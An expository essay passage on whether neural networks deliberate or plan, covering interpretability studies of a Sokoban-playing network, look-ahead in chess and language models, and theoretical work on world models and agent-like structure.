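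This answer works only if observers can agree on how many candidates a system has. Someone could insist that a rock on a ridge considers rolling left and rolling right, and promotes left when the wind blows that way. Sourbut accepts that any such description involves some arbitrary choices, and judges a description by whether it predicts what would happen if circumstances changed. Describing an ant colony as a search for food predicts what the ants will do if someone puts down a crumb. Calling the rock a deliberator adds nothing to what we can already predict from its shape and the wind. A stricter requirement would be that each candidate corresponds to a part of the system that an experimenter could alter separately. Two pheromone trails meet this requirement, but the rock's two directions do not.

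A harder case is a network that scores each of four fixed actions and takes the highest. If the scores for up, down, left and right are 1.2, 0.4, 3.1 and 0.9, it goes left. Sourbut counts this as proper deliberation of a very basic kind, because the network has four candidates and a separate weight for each. If an experimenter blocks the left turn, it can go up instead, whereas a network that outputs only "left" has no alternative to choose.

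By the same reasoning, an image classifier that scores 1,000 categories deliberates among 1,000 candidates, as Sourbut more or less accepts. Programmers wrote the list of options and the rule for choosing the highest score, so the network has learned only the evaluation. That evaluation may be a stored estimate that involves no prediction. The number of candidates is therefore a poor guide to how sophisticated a system is. Better guides are whether the system generates its own candidates, predicts their consequences, and can revise its choice before acting. In 2022 Sourbut thought it unclear whether any artificial system had learned to deliberate without programmers building in the structure.

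### Three tests

An experimenter can change a system's goal without retraining it and see whether its behaviour adapts. Outcome devaluation does roughly this with rats. If the system passes, its responses depend on its present goal and on some knowledge of which actions lead to which outcomes. But a reactive system can also pass if the goal is one of its inputs. A delivery robot might have learned a separate set of responses for each of 50 rooms, and only a request for an unfamiliar room would reveal that it is reactive. A chess program that searches millions of positions can still fail the test if its programmers hard-coded winning as its goal.

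Another test is to allow more time before the system acts. A lookup table gives the same response after an hour as after a second, whereas a search can find a better one. Improvement shows that the system is refining its answer, but not that it is comparing alternatives. The program that finds the square root of two also improves its answer with time, although it has only one guess at each step. A network that scores four actions in a single pass cannot use extra time, so it fails this test even if those scores count as deliberation.

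The most direct test is to find a plan inside the system, alter it, and see whether the behaviour changes to match. This can show that the plan causes the behaviour, but a system that forms only one plan and carries it out would also pass. To show that a system compares plans, an experimenter has to find at least two candidates and show that changing their relative weights changes which one the system carries out.

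### A network that learned Sokoban

Sokoban is a good puzzle for such tests because mistakes can be permanent. The player can push a box but not pull it, so a box in a corner stays there. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a type of network that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. The network is model-free, meaning its programmers gave it neither a world model nor a search algorithm. Training increased the probability of actions that led to more reward.

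The network has three layers, each storing 32 numbers for every square of the board. Before each move it updates all three layers three times, in rounds called ticks. An update to a square depends mainly on the numbers at that square and its neighbours. The numbers carry over from one move to the next, so the network can keep working on a plan while it plays.

Bush and colleagues guessed that the network might store its plan as a set of signposts. They trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it, if ever, and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it, if ever. A linear probe is a simple classifier that calculates a weighted sum of a network's internal numbers for each possible answer and chooses the answer with the highest sum. Each probe used only the 32 numbers for one square in one layer. Because the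 probes are so simple, one that succeeds is probably reading information that the network has already worked out.

The researchers measured success with the macro F1 score, which is 1 for perfect predictions and gives rare answers as much weight as common ones. According to *Interpreting planning in model-free RL*, a plain-language summary of the work, the probes scored above 0.8 for the player's movements and above 0.86 for the boxes in every layer. Probes given only the contents of the square on the board scored about 0.2 and 0.25, a low bar because one square reveals little about a route. Probes also given the surrounding squares scored about 0.46 and 0.52, still far below the probes of the network.

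The network apparently stores where to push each box, but not a numbered list of moves. When Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict the network's action one to ten moves later, the probes did only slightly better than probes given just the board.

### Extra time and altered plans

To see whether the network uses extra time, the researchers made it stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 games, which gave it 15 extra ticks in each. Over those ticks, the plan the probes read from it became a steadily more accurate prediction of its later actions.

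They also designed puzzles with a trap. One box stands next to a target at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target are at the far end. Pushing the first box straight onto its target blocks the corridor and makes the puzzle impossible. The network solved none of 200 such puzzles without extra time, but the vast majority with it. The benefit is much smaller on ordinary puzzles. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) report in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* that a DRC network's solve rate improved by 4.7 per cent when it saw the opening position ten times before moving.

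*Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, presented by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, reports that the network sometimes walks in circles before pushing a box, usually near the start of a puzzle. It interprets this as a way to get more computation, which fits the finding that forced pauses also help. Each step loses the network 0.1 points and solving the puzzle earns 10, so 20 extra steps are worthwhile if they raise the chance of solving it by more than 20 percentage points.

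To test whether the plan causes the behaviour, Bush and colleagues built puzzles with a short route and a long route to the same place. The network normally takes the short one. The researchers edited its memory by adding the numbers that the probes had associated with "never" at squares along the short route, and the numbers for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. They counted a trial as successful only if the network then solved the puzzle by the long route.

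| Layer altered | Player takes long route | Same, random change | Box takes long route | Same, random change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random changes were of similar size, so they show how often disruption alone produces the same result. They worked surprisingly often in some cases, and their success varied widely between random changes. The 200 puzzles of each kind were also rotations and reflections of only 25 designs. Even so, the gap is large, particularly for the player's own route. In the corridor puzzles, similar changes could make the network avoid the trap without extra time, so the researchers could improve its plans as well as spoil them.

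Bush and colleagues also examined the network after every million moves for the first 50 million moves of training, and found that versions with clearer signposts gained more from a pause. This is weaker evidence than the interventions, because many abilities improve together as a network learns.

### How the network builds a route

These results show that the network has a plan, refines it and acts on it. Taufeeque and colleagues examined the connections inside another DRC network to find out whether it compares alternatives. Its memory has 96 channels, each holding one number for every square. They identified 59 as path channels, which store the intended movements of boxes and the player. A high number in a "box right" channel at some square means the network will push a box right from there.

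When the researchers repeatedly erased the information the 59 path channels had stored from earlier moves, the network's solve rate fell by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 per cent. To compare equal numbers, they also erased 37 path channels chosen at random, which still reduced it by 41.3 per cent.

The network builds its routes in four ways:

- It marks the first few squares of possible routes next to boxes and targets.
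- It extends each piece of a route square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. It prefers to continue straight and turns mainly when it cannot.
- If a piece runs into a wall, negative numbers spread back along it and erase it, so another route can take its place.
- If two routes lead from the same square in different directions, each suppresses the other until only the stronger remains.

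The researchers demonstrated the last of these with a box that could reach its target equally well by going down then right, or right then down. Both routes were present with similar strength at the first tick, but within a couple of moves the slightly stronger one had suppressed the other. Cutting the connections between the "down" and "right" channels left both routes active.

The strongest evidence that the network deliberates in Sourbut's sense is that two candidates exist at the same time, one gains weight at the other's expense, and the winner determines what the network does. Nobody programmed this procedure. The way one candidate suppresses the other resembles the stop signals that let a honeybee swarm choose between equally good nest sites.

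The researchers also used their account to change what the network could do. It had been trained only on 10-by-10 boards, and long routes tended to fade before they were complete. The researchers made the connections that extend routes 1.4 times as strong, and the network then solved a puzzle on a 40-by-40 board. A change based on a mistaken account would probably not have worked so well, although one large puzzle is a limited test.

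### Does it have a goal and a world model?

Taufeeque and colleagues make the stronger claim that the network is a mesa-optimiser, Hubinger and colleagues' term for a learned system that is itself an optimiser. The 2019 definition of the term requires a stored objective as well as a search.

There is good evidence that the network searches, but it is doubtful that it stores an objective. The numbers in the path channels act partly as values, because the network keeps high ones and drops low ones. But they don't include a penalty for each step, so a long route doesn't score lower than a short one. The network usually takes the shorter route because the two ends of that route meet sooner, and the researchers exploited this to make it take the longer of two routes. Argentine ants choose the shorter branch of a bridge for much the same reason. In their ICLR presentation, the researchers say more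 cautiously that they had identified "sort of a value function". This doesn't meet a strict reading of the 2019 definition, because the network has no separate rule that it applies to complete plans.

The evidence for a world model is also partial. The connections that extend a route encode how a push changes a box's position, and the negative numbers at walls rule out impossible moves. *Interpreting planning in model-free RL* describes the result as an implicit model that supports planning but does not approximate everything about how the game works.

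The network formed sensible plans even when boards had six boxes instead of four, had walls that appeared and disappeared, or did not show the player. Its success on these unfamiliar puzzles weakens the view that it only follows an elaborate heuristic. The network does spread signals across a grid until they connect, but this is compatible with deliberation, because a search also has to consist of simple steps.

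It is less clear how far the results apply to other networks. DRC networks store information square by square, which suits a game played on a grid. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a different type of network and in a simple version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a general-purpose network would learn to plan in an arbitrary environment. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same main mechanisms in four more DRC networks, but could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels in the network they studied most closely.

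### Looking ahead in chess and rhyme

*Evidence of learned look-ahead in a chess-playing neural network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) tested for look-ahead in a more complicated game, using the network from Leela Chess Zero with its search turned off. In positions with one clearly best line of play, a probe could predict the move the network would play after its next one with 92 per cent accuracy. Disturbing the network's information about the square where that later move would end often changed its choice of next move, and had a much larger effect than disturbing most other squares.

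The network therefore uses a future move to choose the present one. This is look-ahead along one good line, which is different from comparing several, and Bush and colleagues note that the study did not investigate a broader ability to plan. Diogo Cruz's follow-up, *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025), reports that the network can use information about positions up to seven moves ahead and that it considers alternative lines. How far it looks ahead depends heavily on the position. Because the network has a fixed number of layers, it cannot improve its choice by taking longer, so it would fail the test of extra time.

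Language models produce text one token at a time, but they can prepare for a word before they reach it. In *On the biology of a large language model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, they found internal activity associated with both "rabbit" and "habit". The model normally ended the line with "rabbit". When they suppressed the "rabbit" activity, it wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they inserted activity for "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green".

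The model had two candidate words available and wrote the line to suit the one that prevailed, which resembles deliberation more closely than looking ahead along a single course of action does. However, the evidence covers only particular poems. Taufeeque and colleagues point out that explanations of this kind hold only for the prompt examined, whereas an analysis of a network's connections applies to every input. Nainani and colleagues also found, in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025), that the smaller model Gemma-2-2B improvised on the same rhyming task instead of choosing its final word in advance.

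### The agent-like structure problem

Experiments can examine only one system at a time, but a general theorem might show that any system with sufficiently impressive behaviour must contain certain parts. The alignment researcher John Wentworth calls the search for such a theorem the agent-like structure problem. Thomas Kwa's version, written for a prize, asks for a proof that any system that steers distant parts of the world into a small set of states very probably has an internal world model and a search process. The probability should approach 1 as the system becomes larger or more powerful. Wentworth adds that the steering must be robust.

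Wentworth uses "search process" to mean a part of the system that takes in a problem or goal and produces a plan or solution, with almost no other connection to the rest of the system. It need not list every action and check its consequences. The world model should likewise be a separate part that the search can consult. A proof that a system merely behaves *as if* it had these parts would not count, because the same proof would apply to a lookup table.

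People have proposed several counterexamples:

- A nuclear bomb affects everything for miles around without a model or a search. But it leaves its surroundings in one of an enormous number of disordered states, not a small set, and it does the same thing wherever it is.
- A virus can make a whole population cough. If it doesn't evolve, though, immunity or a vaccine can stop it, so its steering is not very robust.
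- A computer can run a script that exploits a security flaw and takes over other machines. It stops working once somebody fixes the flaw, and a programmer with a world model wrote the script.
- A species can spread across a continent and transform it, even if no single animal plans anything. Natural selection adapts the species as conditions change, so the steering can be robust.

The spreading species is the hardest of these to dismiss, because its DNA reflects past environments and selection among variants could be described as a very short-sighted search. But neither the DNA nor the selection is a separate part with a narrow connection to the rest, so accepting them would weaken the claim considerably.

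Another objection is that a system could mix modelling and planning. A program could start with a rough plan and repeatedly sample possible world models. Each time, it would check how well each model fits the evidence, then adjust the plan slightly to suit each one, giving more weight to those that fit better. Eventually it should reach the same plan as a program that models the world first and then plans, yet it would never store a best model. It would still use world models briefly, so this is a better objection to the requirement of separate parts than to the idea that planning needs a model. The mixed program would also generally need more computation, and perhaps one could prove that the most efficient systems keep modelling and planning separate.

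The Sokoban network is a small, real example of such mixing. The connections that encode how boxes move also extend the plan, and the same numbers represent a route and its value. This doesn't refute the conjecture, which is about what is likely as systems become more powerful. Wentworth sets a higher standard for disproving it than for proving it, because a proof needs only one realistic mathematical framework, while a disproof would have to rule out all of them.

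### A theorem about world models

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a related result about agents whose actions depend on their goal and on what has happened so far. A goal can be a sequence of up to n steps, such as reaching one place and then another, or a choice between such sequences. An agent is competent if, for every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. With δ = 0.1, for example, it succeeds at least 90 per cent as often as a perfect agent would.

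The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can observe them fully, and that some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other. It also assumes that the probabilities of moving between states don't change over time, that at least two actions are available, and that the agent always does the same thing given the same history and goal.

Under these conditions, someone who knows only how the agent responds to goals can estimate the probability P that an action in one state leads to another. For n greater than 1, the error is at most

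`√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )`

Suppose an action works half the time and δ is 0.1. The error is at most about 0.24 if the agent can handle goals with 11 steps, and about 0.07 if it can handle 101. The error is also at most about 0.07 for an agent with δ = 0.9 that can handle goals with 1,001 steps, even though that agent may succeed only a tenth as often as a perfect one. For a rare event with P = 0.01, the limit for 101 steps and δ = 0.1 is about 0.015, which is larger than P itself, so the agent may not have learned that the event can happen.

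The proof works by offering the agent choices between incompatible goals. For example, a robot might have to commit either to a door opening more than 50 times in 100 attempts or to it opening at most 50 times. If it chooses "more than 50", it is acting as if the door opens at least about half the time. The experimenter then raises the number to 60, 70 and 80. If the robot changes its choice at around 70, the door probably opens about 70 per cent of the time. A less competent robot might change at a different number, which is why the error depends on δ.

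Richens and colleagues prove, however, that an agent that pursues only immediate results need not reveal anything about these probabilities, even if it is perfect at all goals concerning the next state, because it has to know only which action is best, not by how much.

The theorem is a serious challenge to Brooks's view that intelligent behaviour needs no model, at least for agents that can pursue many long sequences of goals. It doesn't apply to a thermostat or a can-collecting robot with one fixed task. It also gives no reason to think that the agent searches, because a huge table of the best action for every history and goal would satisfy all the conditions. An experimenter could extract the probabilities by querying the table, but the table would never predict an outcome or compare two plans. The theorem depends only on an agent's responses, so it gives the same result for any two agents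 that respond alike, even if only one of them searches.

For this reason the theorem does not solve the agent-like structure problem. Wentworth also wants a solution to allow for facts that the system cannot observe, and Richens and colleagues assume there are none. The theorem does show that a competent general agent must have information about how its world works, but not whether the agent stores that information as a separate model and searches through it.

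### Must a simulator of a planner plan?

Sourbut has suggested a possible step towards an answer, which he calls a planner-simulator conjecture. Roughly, the conjecture is that the simplest simulator of a planner contains something homomorphic to a planner, meaning a part whose steps correspond to the planner's own. He proposed it without proof in an online comment, as an idea he had recently been considering.

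The word "simplest" excludes lookup tables, which are far longer than a program that searches. If the conjecture is true, a system that learned the simplest way to predict people's plans accurately would also have the machinery to plan.

The conjecture probably needs more conditions. In an empty field, a planner might compare a hundred routes to a tree and always choose the straight one, but the simplest simulator of that planner would just head for the tree. Such a short cut would be harder to find if the obstacles varied, so the conjecture is more plausible for planners that face many different problems. Training also may not find the simplest simulator. The chess network that Ruoss and colleagues trained to imitate Stockfish's evaluations is not a counterexample, because it copies Stockfish imperfectly and is far from simple. Researchers would have to look inside it, as they did with the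 Sokoban networks, to find out whether it had learned some search of its own.
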